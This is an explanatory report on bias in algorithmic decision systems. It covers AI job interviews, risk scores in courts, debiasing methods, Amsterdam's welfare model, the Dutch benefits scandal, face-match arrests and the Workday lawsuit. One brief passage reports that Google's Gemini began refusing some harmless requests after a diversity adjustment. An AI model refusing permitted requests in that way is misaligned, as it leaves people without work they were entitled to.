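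### Conducting and scoring interviews

Newer systems conduct the interview themselves. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible, and the main results compare the 53,660 assigned directly to an AI or a human interviewer (*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, 2026).

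Applicants interviewed by an AI were 12 percent more likely to receive a job offer, 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to still be there after 30 days, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) attribute the gains to more consistent interviews that drew out more relevant information, and report that the people hired were no less productive.

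eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7 percent of the AI interviews, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review them. More importantly for the question of bias, the headline results are averages over all applicants, so they could improve even if the gap between groups widened.

For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and asked applicants to record answers to interview questions. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then independently scored the same 1,019 interviews. The AI scored women 0.19 standard deviations higher than the recruiters did, and black, Hispanic and other under-represented applicants 0.21 standard deviations higher.

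| | All scored applicants | Recruiters' top quarter | AI's top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 63% | 48% |
| Under-represented racial groups | 32% | 30% | 37% |

Avery and colleagues emphasise that the AI's shortlist was more diverse, but the recruiters' shortlist was closer to the mix of applicants. If the top quarter had gone forward, the AI would have selected men at about 0.64 times the rate of women, a statistically significant difference that breaks the four-fifths rule. The recruiters would have selected women at about 0.85 times the rate of men, which is within the rule, so an auditor who looked only at impact ratios would have flagged the AI but not the recruiters.

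Whether the AI was biased against men depends on whether its scores were right, so the researchers checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles a year later. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. Only the AI's score predicted which unemployed applicants had found work. Neither score predicted individual outcomes well, since even the AI's explained only about 2 percent of the variation in who found a new job or role.

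Getting a job also doesn't show that someone does it well. Most of the 100 largest US companies use this AI tool, so some applicants with high scores may have found work because another employer used it too. The scores would then look accurate even if those applicants were not better workers.

The recruiters scored five answers for each applicant, and their scores for the later answers almost always followed their score for the first, with correlations above 0.80. The AI's correlations were about 0.5. Each extra answer improved the AI's predictions, whereas the recruiters' predictions barely improved after the first. The recruiters' scores also drifted over the day. But the comparison probably includes only a handful of recruiters, because each scored about 250 interviews.

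The recorded interviews put many applicants off. Requiring one reduced the share who continued by 45 percentage points, compared with 17 points for a live online interview with a person, and it deterred highly qualified applicants too. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete one. In a separate survey, people with suitable skills rated recorded interviews as less fair than live ones and expected more competition. An employer who adopts such a system may therefore score women more favourably but interview fewer of them. The drop would not show up in a comparison of scores, which includes only applicants who completed the interview.

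### When people use the tool

In most courts and companies, a person sees the algorithm's advice and then decides, so the choice is not between a person and an algorithm. The person can correct the algorithm's mistakes but can also make new ones.

Virginia gave judges a risk score to help them sentence people convicted of non-violent felonies. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to high-scoring people and shorter sentences to low-scoring people, but reoffending did not clearly fall. One reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as risky largely because of their age. This leniency may not have been a mistake, because many judges think young people are less to blame for their crimes and so deserve shorter sentences, and a prediction of reoffending does not measure blame. Some of the judges'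 apparent errors in the New York simulation may also have been deliberate, so its results should be treated with caution.

Other departures from the scores are harder to defend. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score when setting bail, and made release without a cash payment the default for people with low or moderate scores. Alex Albright found that judges overrode this default more often for black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. Part of the difference arose because judges in counties with more white residents followed the new policy more closely. An audit of the score would not have detected this difference in treatment.

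Recruiters also depart from the software's advice when they have time to review applications. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research in which recruiters with fewer applications shortlisted 18 to 31 percent of the applicants ranked in the bottom half. Employers using pymetrics received an average of 2,404 applications per position, too many for anyone to review them all.

People who review applications may accept the software's bias. In 2025 Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, and tested how simulated AI recommendations affected their choices. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, the participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations favoured a racial group, the participants favoured it too, whichever group it was. When the bias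 was severe, they followed the recommendations up to about 90 percent of the time. The bias fell by about 13 percent when participants took a test of unconscious associations before choosing.

The participants were in an online study and had less reason than a recruiter to question the advice. Judges have more experience and stronger views, which may be why they overrode the scores more readily. Still, neither result supports the common assurance that a human reviewer will catch an algorithm's bias. The reviewers in the Washington experiment adopted a bias they had not shown before, and the judges in Kentucky introduced a disparity into decisions based on the same score. To learn how a tool affects people, an auditor has to compare the final decisions made with and without it.

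### One manager or one vendor

A remaining objection to using human decisions as a baseline is that a biased manager affects applicants to one firm, whereas a vendor such as pymetrics can affect applicants to many firms.

A small bias in a widely used model can do less harm than a large bias among a few human managers. Suppose that managers at 10 of 100 employers have a callback gap of 20 percentage points against black applicants, and managers at the other 90 have none. A black applicant who applies to ten of the employers at random loses an average of 0.2 interviews. If all 100 switch to a model with a gap of 1 point, the average loss falls to 0.1, even though the applicant now faces some bias at every employer.

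The risk of a shared model is that a faulty update affects every employer at once. If an update raises the model's gap from 1 point to 5, the loss at each employer rises from 0.1 to 0.5 interviews, whereas if one more employer hires a manager with a 20-point gap, the average loss rises only from 0.20 to 0.22. A correction to the model spreads just as fast, which is the advantage Mullainathan had in mind, but only if someone notices the fault.

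Most of the hiring studies compared one tool with the recruiters at a single organisation, so they could not show whether sharing a vendor led employers to reject the same people repeatedly. Hoffman, Kahn and Li covered 15 firms, but they followed only the workers whom managers hired.

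## Experiments with removing bias, and what it costs

Mullainathan's case for algorithms depends on developers being able to correct them, but Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that common corrections can do harm. Researchers have tested most of these corrections on past records, while the city of Amsterdam tried one on welfare applicants.

### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can change the training data, the aim of the training or the cut-off for decisions.

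Developers who change the data often use reweighting. Suppose a city has records of 100 past welfare investigations, 50 from each of two groups. Investigators found errors in 20 applications from group A and 30 from group B. If the city thinks the difference reflects past bias, it can give each record a weight based on its group and whether investigators found an error. The weight is the number of such records the city would expect if errors were equally common in both groups, divided by the actual number.

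| Group | Investigators' finding | Actual records | Expected records | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Error | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| A | No error | 30 | 25 | 0.83 |
| B | Error | 30 | 25 | 0.83 |
| B | No error | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |

During training, a wrong prediction on a record with a weight of 1.25 counts as 1.25 mistakes. Errors are now equally common in both groups, so characteristics typical of group B are less useful to the model as warning signs.

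A developer can also add a penalty to the training objective. Normally the program looks for the formula with the smallest prediction error. With a penalty, it minimises:

$$\text{error} + \lambda \times \text{disparity}$$

Suppose one model is wrong about 10 percent of people and has a 20-point gap in selection rates, while another is wrong about 11 percent and has a 5-point gap. The program chooses the model with the lower total, which is the error rate plus λ times the gap. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.120 and 0.115, so it chooses the second model. If λ is 0.05, the totals are 0.110 and 0.1125, so it chooses the first. Setting a maximum gap as a constraint has a similar effect.

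The remaining option is to leave the model unchanged and give each group its own cut-off. The operator then has to know each person's group when making the decision. With reweighting or a penalty, the developer needs that information only during training.

### Who gains and who loses from separate cut-offs

Suppose a county has 100 places on a programme for people at risk of losing their homes. A calibrated model estimates each applicant's risk.

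| Estimated risk | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 20 |
| 70% | 30 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 30 |
| 10% | 190 | 340 |

With a single cut-off of 70 percent, the county helps 80 people from group A and 20 from group B. It reaches 61 of the 80 people in group A who would otherwise lose their homes (76 percent), but only 16 of the 68 in group B (24 percent). To equalise those shares, it can raise the cut-off to 80 percent for group A and lower it to 60 percent for group B. It then helps 50 people from each group and reaches half of the people in each group who would otherwise lose their homes.

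Thirty people in group A lose their places, of whom 21 needed them. Thirty people in group B gain places, of whom 18 needed them. The programme therefore reaches 74 people in need instead of 77, and the loss is:

$$30 \times (0.70 - 0.60) = 3$$

The loss is small because the people newly chosen are at nearly as much risk as the people they replace. If their risk were only 20 percent, a swap of the same size would raise the loss to 15. In either case, the county turns away someone from group A with a 70 percent risk and helps someone from group B whose risk is lower.

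### How much accuracy a correction costs

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that removing bias from detention decisions normally means preventing less violent crime. If a court will detain a fixed number of people and wants to prevent as much violent crime as possible, it should detain the riskiest, which means using one risk cut-off for everyone. Any other rule detains a less risky person in place of a riskier one.

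They estimated the cost using records of 3,377 defendants from Broward County. They trained their own risk model that did not use race, then compared different rules for detaining 30 percent of the defendants. In the table, low-risk detainees are people the single cut-off would have released.

| Rule | Detainees who are low-risk | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates for black and white defendants | 17% | 9% |
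| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single cut-off, by comparison, detained 39 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants.

Other researchers found that removing bias barely reduced accuracy. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes with limited capacity. A Kansas county wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of going back to jail. San Jose, California, had too few inspectors to check all its rental buildings for dangerous conditions every year. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the students most likely to drop out. The fourth programme was hypothetical and would have helped teachers appeal for classroom funding.

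The researchers set separate cut-offs using earlier records, then tested them on later ones. In Kansas, the uncorrected models had reached white people in need at a rate 40 to 100 percent higher than the rate for black people in need. The correction made the two rates nearly equal. In all four programmes, the share of chosen cases that were correct changed by less than one percentage point.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because places were scarce. The El Salvador programme would have chosen 10,000 of about 300,000 students, leaving many in great need just below the cut-off, so swapping some of them in would lose little. They expect larger losses when a programme has more places, or when the data predict need much better in one group than in another. That would help to explain the Broward result, since a court that detains 30 percent of defendants has a much lower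 cut-off, but they did not test the explanation. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, reached the related mathematical conclusion that the trade-off depends on how closely the chance of having the outcome is aligned with the chance of belonging to the group.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Indiana Law Journal, 2025), the law professor Ignacio Cofone and the management scholar Warut Khern-am-nuai report that, even for COMPAS, fairness constraints did not necessarily make predictions of reoffending less accurate. They also argue that critics measure accuracy against the wrong standard. If the police arrest black people more readily, a corrected model may predict crime more accurately even though it predicts arrests less accurately.

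This is a good objection to estimates of the harm from constraints when they are based on arrests for minor offences. It is weaker against the Broward estimate, which used violent offences, for which arrest records are probably less distorted. Defenders of constraints also cannot use distorted arrest records to prove that a correction does no harm. *It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, criticises researchers for using the COMPAS data as a standard test of fairness methods without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice. The hospital study could settle a similar question in health care because it had a separate measure of how ill patients were.

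### Equally accurate models with different disparities

Correcting bias need not make decisions worse if the original model was not the best available. The Broward proof assumes a court that already makes perfect use of its information, and COMPAS did not. When a defendant with a new violent arrest was randomly paired with one without, COMPAS gave the first defendant the higher score 73 percent of the time. The simple model that Corbett-Davies and colleagues built did so 75 percent of the time.

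Two models can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of each would repay. Model X rejects everyone who would default, but also 20 women who would repay. Model Y also rejects everyone who would default, but wrongly rejects 10 men and 10 women. Each model is wrong about 20 of the 200 applicants. Model X approves 60 men and 40 women, an impact ratio of 0.67, while model Y approves 50 of each. The lender loses nothing by choosing model Y, but 10 men who would repay are denied loans that model X would have approved.

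These differences arise from ordinary choices, such as which inputs to include, and even from chance. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) retrained one type of model up to 100 times on random samples of the same census data. Each time, they picked the version with the smallest disparity on a second set of data and tested it on a third. On average, trying more versions reduced the disparity on the third set without reducing performance.

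They also calculated when a trade-off becomes unavoidable. Let a model's performance be the share of people with the outcome whom it correctly flags, minus its false positive rate. Then a rule with equal selection rates and the same performance exists as long as that performance is no higher than:

$$U^* = 1 - \min\left(\frac{n_1}{n_+}, \frac{n_2}{n_-}\right)(p_1 - p_2)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the higher and lower base rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups with those rates, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of people with and without the outcome. With ProPublica's figures for Broward, the limit is 0.91. COMPAS correctly flagged 65 percent of people with a new arrest and wrongly flagged 35 percent of the rest, so its performance was only 0.30.

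A company therefore cannot defend a mediocre model by pointing to different base rates. But the formula covers every way of dividing people up, including ways nobody could find without already knowing the outcomes. In Rodolfa and colleagues' first experiment, in Kansas, every uncorrected model had a significant disparity, so picking the best of them would not have eliminated it.

In US law, such a model can serve as the less discriminatory alternative in the third step of a disparate impact case. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that companies should have to look for such models before using a model with a disparate impact. Developers already compare many versions for accuracy and could compare disparities at the same time, whereas a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the software to find such a model.

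The lender Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found lower approval rates for black applicants than for white ones. The monitor then tried different combinations of inputs and settings, and found several models with less disparity whose performance was within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own measure. Upstart said the monitor's approach "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt it. The work had taken most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

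The two sides disagreed about how closely an alternative must match the performance of the lender's model. A model within the margin of uncertainty may still be slightly worse, and across many loans a slight difference could cost the lender a substantial amount. But if lenders could reject any alternative that might be slightly worse, the duty to search for one would achieve little. According to Black and colleagues, courts and agencies have sometimes asked for alternatives that are "equally effective" and sometimes for ones that are only "comparably effective".

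The federal standard for lending has since changed. Under the old commentary, a lender had to show that a practice with less impact could not reasonably meet its business needs equally well (Steptoe, *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its lending regulation effective July 21, 2026, though it is unclear whether courts will accept its reading of the law (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). Two organisations sued over the change in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, is unaffected. Fourteen state attorneys general maintain that disparate impact law remains enforceable (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office,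 *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*).

### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Caseworkers had been making that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. An investigation is a serious intrusion, because officials can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share finding real problems.

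Amsterdam also wanted to avoid another scandal. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and resigned over it in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the precautions the city took. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It gave the model 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project.

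A council representing welfare recipients persuaded the city to drop some inputs, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate.

Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations and tested it on applications that caseworkers had already handled. Investigators rechecked the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports later obtained the totals and published them in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

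| Measure, before correction | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers and found the opposite pattern, with caseworkers wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

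The city then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. On the test applications, this removed most of the gap by nationality. It also widened the gap in the last row of the table and increased the disadvantage of full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart had warned the city that correcting one group's results would not guarantee fairness for others, such as migrant women.

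In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. An official rechecked each flagged case before any investigation, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the project's public record. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and it was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding cases that needed investigation.

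The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. A higher cut-off could have fixed the excess. Lighthouse Reports found no simple explanation for the reversal of the bias, though chance may have contributed, since the pilot was small. The city also admitted that deciding whether a case "needed investigation" was partly subjective, so its measurements of bias depended on the investigators' judgement.

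Members of the team wanted another year to improve the model. But they could not be sure it did not discriminate, and in November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Applications went back to the caseworkers. The city's own test had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center article.

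Amsterdam's experience shows why a good result on old cases is not enough. Pymetrics had also constrained its models during training, and some still had adverse impact on later applicants. But Amsterdam's experience does not prove that reweighting fails in general. Rodolfa and colleagues' corrections held up on later records, though they used a different method and did not depend on investigators' opinions in the same way.

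### Levelling down

A screening model might detect 90 percent of cancers in one group and 70 percent in another. If the developer cannot improve detection in the second group, it could close the gap by missing more cancers in the first, which would help nobody. Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), by Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell, argues that many fairness methods level down because they reduce the gap without regard to how. It proposes minimum standards instead, such as detecting at least 85 percent of cancers in every group.

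One reply is that the objection does not apply when places are limited. In the housing example, people in group B gained the places that people in group A lost, which may be unfair to group A but is not levelling down. The objection applies better to Meta's advertising system, because in most tests of the hair product advert both racial groups saw less of it.

Defenders can also argue that demanding equal performance gives companies a reason to improve. After *Gender Shades*, three companies quickly reduced their errors for darker-skinned women. This argument is convincing only if companies can improve their models soon, because the incentive doesn't help patients whose cancers the model misses in the meantime.

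The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that levelling down makes things better in one respect, equality, but denies that it must make them better overall. On that view, an auditor can count a gap as a fault without recommending that a developer remove it regardless of the consequences.

Minimum standards have a downside too. To detect 85 percent of cancers in the second group with the same model, doctors would have to lower the cut-off and send more healthy people for further tests. The extra tests are often justified for cancer, but wrongly flagging more people would be harder to justify if a flag led to a welfare investigation.

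### Language models and image generators

The simplest way to correct bias in a language model is to tell it not to discriminate, but such instructions stopped working in the realistic hiring tests described earlier. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added company names, descriptions of company culture taken from careers pages, and limits such as accepting only the top 10 percent of candidates. The gaps between groups appeared both in commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and in models whose inner workings are open to researchers.

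Karvonen and Marks then tried a correction inside the models. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, and these tend to differ in a consistent direction between, for example, résumés with black names and résumés with white names. If the two groups average +2 and −2 along that direction, the researchers can set the value to 0 for every résumé, which leaves later stages of the model little information about race. They found the directions using simple artificial examples, but the correction also worked on the realistic requests. It reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all, with little loss of performance.

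Only someone with access to a model's internals can do this, so an employer who rents a commercial model has to rely on the developer. The correction also doesn't address differences in schooling or experience, so it could not have helped the applicants whom Duke Power's diploma requirement excluded.

Later work does not settle how often employers would need to correct a model for bias. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), an early-stage study, found that a model matching candidates to work gave very little weight to sex or ethnicity. Models have also shifted between generations from favouring white names to favouring black ones, so a correction designed for one model may be wrong for its successor.

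Google's attempt to reduce bias in its image generator is a well-known case of overcorrection. Image generators had tended to produce stereotypes, so Google adjusted its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people. In February 2024, users who asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 got some that showed black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and explained that its adjustment had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It added that the model had also begun refusing some harmless requests. Google restored the feature in stages from August 2024.

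Showing a range of people is a sensible default when someone asks for a picture of a doctor, because doctors vary, but not when the user specifies a particular historical group. Google had applied the same correction to both kinds of request, and testing only the first kind would not have revealed the fault.

### When a correction is itself unequal treatment

US employment law has banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race or sex since 1991, when Congress also wrote disparate impact into Title VII. For government decisions such as bail, Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect race-specific cut-offs to trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, because a court could release a black defendant and detain an equally risky white one.

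Timing also matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. But the Court said that before employers give a test, they may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

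That distinction favours corrections made during development. A model chosen from several equally accurate versions applies the same rule to every applicant, and nobody loses a result they have already earned. Reweighting is harder to classify, because the developer weights records differently by group even though the finished model does not use anyone's group. Opponents regard any choice made to change racial results as suspect. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association has asked a federal court to strike down the rule, arguing that it pushes lenders into race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. If courts accept that argument broadly, a lender could be sued whether it ignores a less discriminatory model or chooses it.

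## Individual cases: investigations, lawsuits and incident counts

Statistics about groups seldom show what happened to any one person. An investigation or lawsuit can, by tracing a decision from the software's output to the official or manager who acted on it and then to the person it affected. Such cases can establish that a harm happened and how, but not how common it is, because they usually come to light when something has gone badly wrong, and few people investigate the decisions that went well.

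A single case can still disprove a general assurance. If a police force says that its officers always look for more evidence before acting on a face match, one arrest made without doing so shows that the claim is false.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare. About 583,000 households received this benefit when the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the tax authority handled it. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority's benefits office ran a risk model every month before paying out childcare and rent benefits. The model scored new applications and changes to existing ones on weighted indicators, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring cases by hand. According to the benefits office's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*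 (2024), the model never decided whether anyone was entitled to a benefit.

One indicator in the model was whether the applicant was Dutch. Another was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, a proxy for nationality because the office used it to work out how long someone had been in the country. In a letter to parliament, the junior finance minister compared about 79,000 people whom officials checked because of the model with everyone who received the benefits (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those checked.

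Because nationality was itself an input, two applications identical in every other respect could get different scores, which is the kind of unequal treatment a paired test looks for. Over-representation alone would not have shown this, since it might have reflected real differences in how often people made mistakes. Nationality could not lead to selection on its own, but it raised the chance. The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the finance minister the following year.

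The worst harm came after selection. Officials could ask for documents, and until the end of 2019 they applied the law strictly. If some information was missing, or a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution, officials could stop the benefit and demand the money back.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers €10,000. The parents owe the other €2,000 but have proof of payment for only €1,800. If officials had covered the same proportion of the proven €11,800, the benefit would have been €9,833 and the parents would have had to repay €167. Under the strict reading, they had to repay the whole €10,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld that reading until October 2019.

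The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and many of them faced debts of tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, a month before the government resigned, that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all contributed to the injustice. A second inquiry, in 2024, criticised the model more directly, finding that it lacked statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment. It also found that the office had treated a high score as a sign of fraud, although the model was meant to find applications likely to contain errors.

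### How much was the algorithm's doing

The model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of cases. That rate reflected the strictness of the law as well as the quality of the predictions, because an official who can cancel a benefit over one missing document will find grounds to cut many honest claims.

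More than 80,000 people made those applications, and the agency that compensates victims of the scandal has recognised about 5,500 of them as victims. That is equivalent to about one in six of the nearly 35,000 parents who were wrongly accused, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different counts. The model may also have affected other families indirectly, because the benefits office passed the model's scores to fraud investigators. The consultancy PwC found in 2023 that this sharing had not directly led to cuts in benefits.

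Many of the other victims came under suspicion without a risk score. Fraud teams investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of the parents who used them. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the office for treating 232 such families too harshly.

The benefits office's study tested whether officials were harsher towards people the model had selected. Staff who had not worked on the model's cases reviewed the files of 600 childcare applications that the model had selected and 600 that officials had checked because the benefit was large.

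| | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Officials asked for information | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| Applicant sent no reply or an incomplete one | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Officials then sent a reminder | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |

Among people who had not fully replied, officials reduced or stopped the benefit without a reminder for about two thirds of those in the model's group and 93 percent of those in the other group. The study found no sign that officials treated people the model selected more harshly. Two outside professors checked its methods.

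But the office had singled out everyone in both groups for a check. The result suggests that the office was harsh towards everyone it checked, not that being checked did no harm. A model that sends more foreign parents into a harsh process harms them disproportionately, even when officials treat everyone in that process alike.

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) argues that discrimination was central to the model's design from the start. Its *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), which answers questions about the investigation, describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. Both descriptions fit the evidence. Under the same law, officials would still have ruined families with a fair model, though more of those families would have been Dutch. A proportionate law would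 have made ruinous debts over a missing receipt rare, but foreign parents would still have faced more checks and delays if the model had stayed the same.

Amsterdam's later welfare model left out nationality, but not all other countries have done the same. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reports that benefit agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia still use systems that appear to flag certain groups disproportionately. The Dutch case is a good reason to investigate those systems, but it does not show how many people they harm.

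### Wrongful arrests after face matches

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a black man, in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. A thief had stolen watches from a shop in 2018, and a facial recognition search using a blurry still from the security footage had returned Williams's old driving licence photograph. A detective then put the photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen the footage but not the theft itself picked out Williams.

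A line-up is a poor check on a face search. The software searches a very large database for faces that resemble the suspect's, so an innocent person it returns is likely to look like the suspect to a witness too. A witness who then picks that person seems to confirm the match independently, but both errors come from the same resemblance.

The same thing happened to Porcha Woodruff. Detroit police arrested her for carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, although nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. The victim had picked an old photograph of Woodruff from a line-up after a facial recognition search.

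The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a facial recognition match by January 2025. Most of those arrested were black. The newspaper found that police could have ruled out most of the suspects with basic checks, such as confirming an alibi, comparing tattoos or following up fingerprints. It also examined detailed records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a face match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Another case followed in April 2025, when New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a face match, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described.

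These cases disprove the assurance that human checks reliably catch the software's mistakes. They don't establish an error rate, because there is no national record of how many searches American police run or how many lead to an arrest. The known cases are also a minimum, because police often do not tell defendants that they used face recognition. Someone who pleaded guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail might never learn that a false match had led to the arrest.

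There are also too few cases to show why most of the people in them were black. Some software produces more false matches for black people, but the British tests showed that the mix of people police search for matters too. Officers may also rely more readily on a match when the suspect is black.

In 2024, Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to bar its police from arresting anyone without evidence beyond a face match or a line-up based on one. That rule would have protected Williams regardless of which software the police had used.

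### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched lawsuit over hiring software is against Workday, whose products employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), a Columbus' BIN 1230 article relaying a Reuters report, says that Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and every employer rejected him. Some rejections arrived within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that no person reviewed the application. They also argue that Morehouse College, a historically black institution listed on Mobley's résumé, could act as a proxy for race.

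The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing staff and so reproduces past bias, which Workday disputes. One of the tools at issue, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday's system incorporates game-based assessments from pymetrics. Workday told the court that this feature only connects employers to other companies' AI.

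Workday did not employ the people who rejected Mobley, so the case depends on whether a software vendor can be liable for hiring discrimination. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let claims of disparate impact proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent when its tools recommend some candidates and reject others. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Workday would not be liable on the agent theory if employers chose all the criteria themselves, because its software would then only apply those criteria, as a spreadsheet can.

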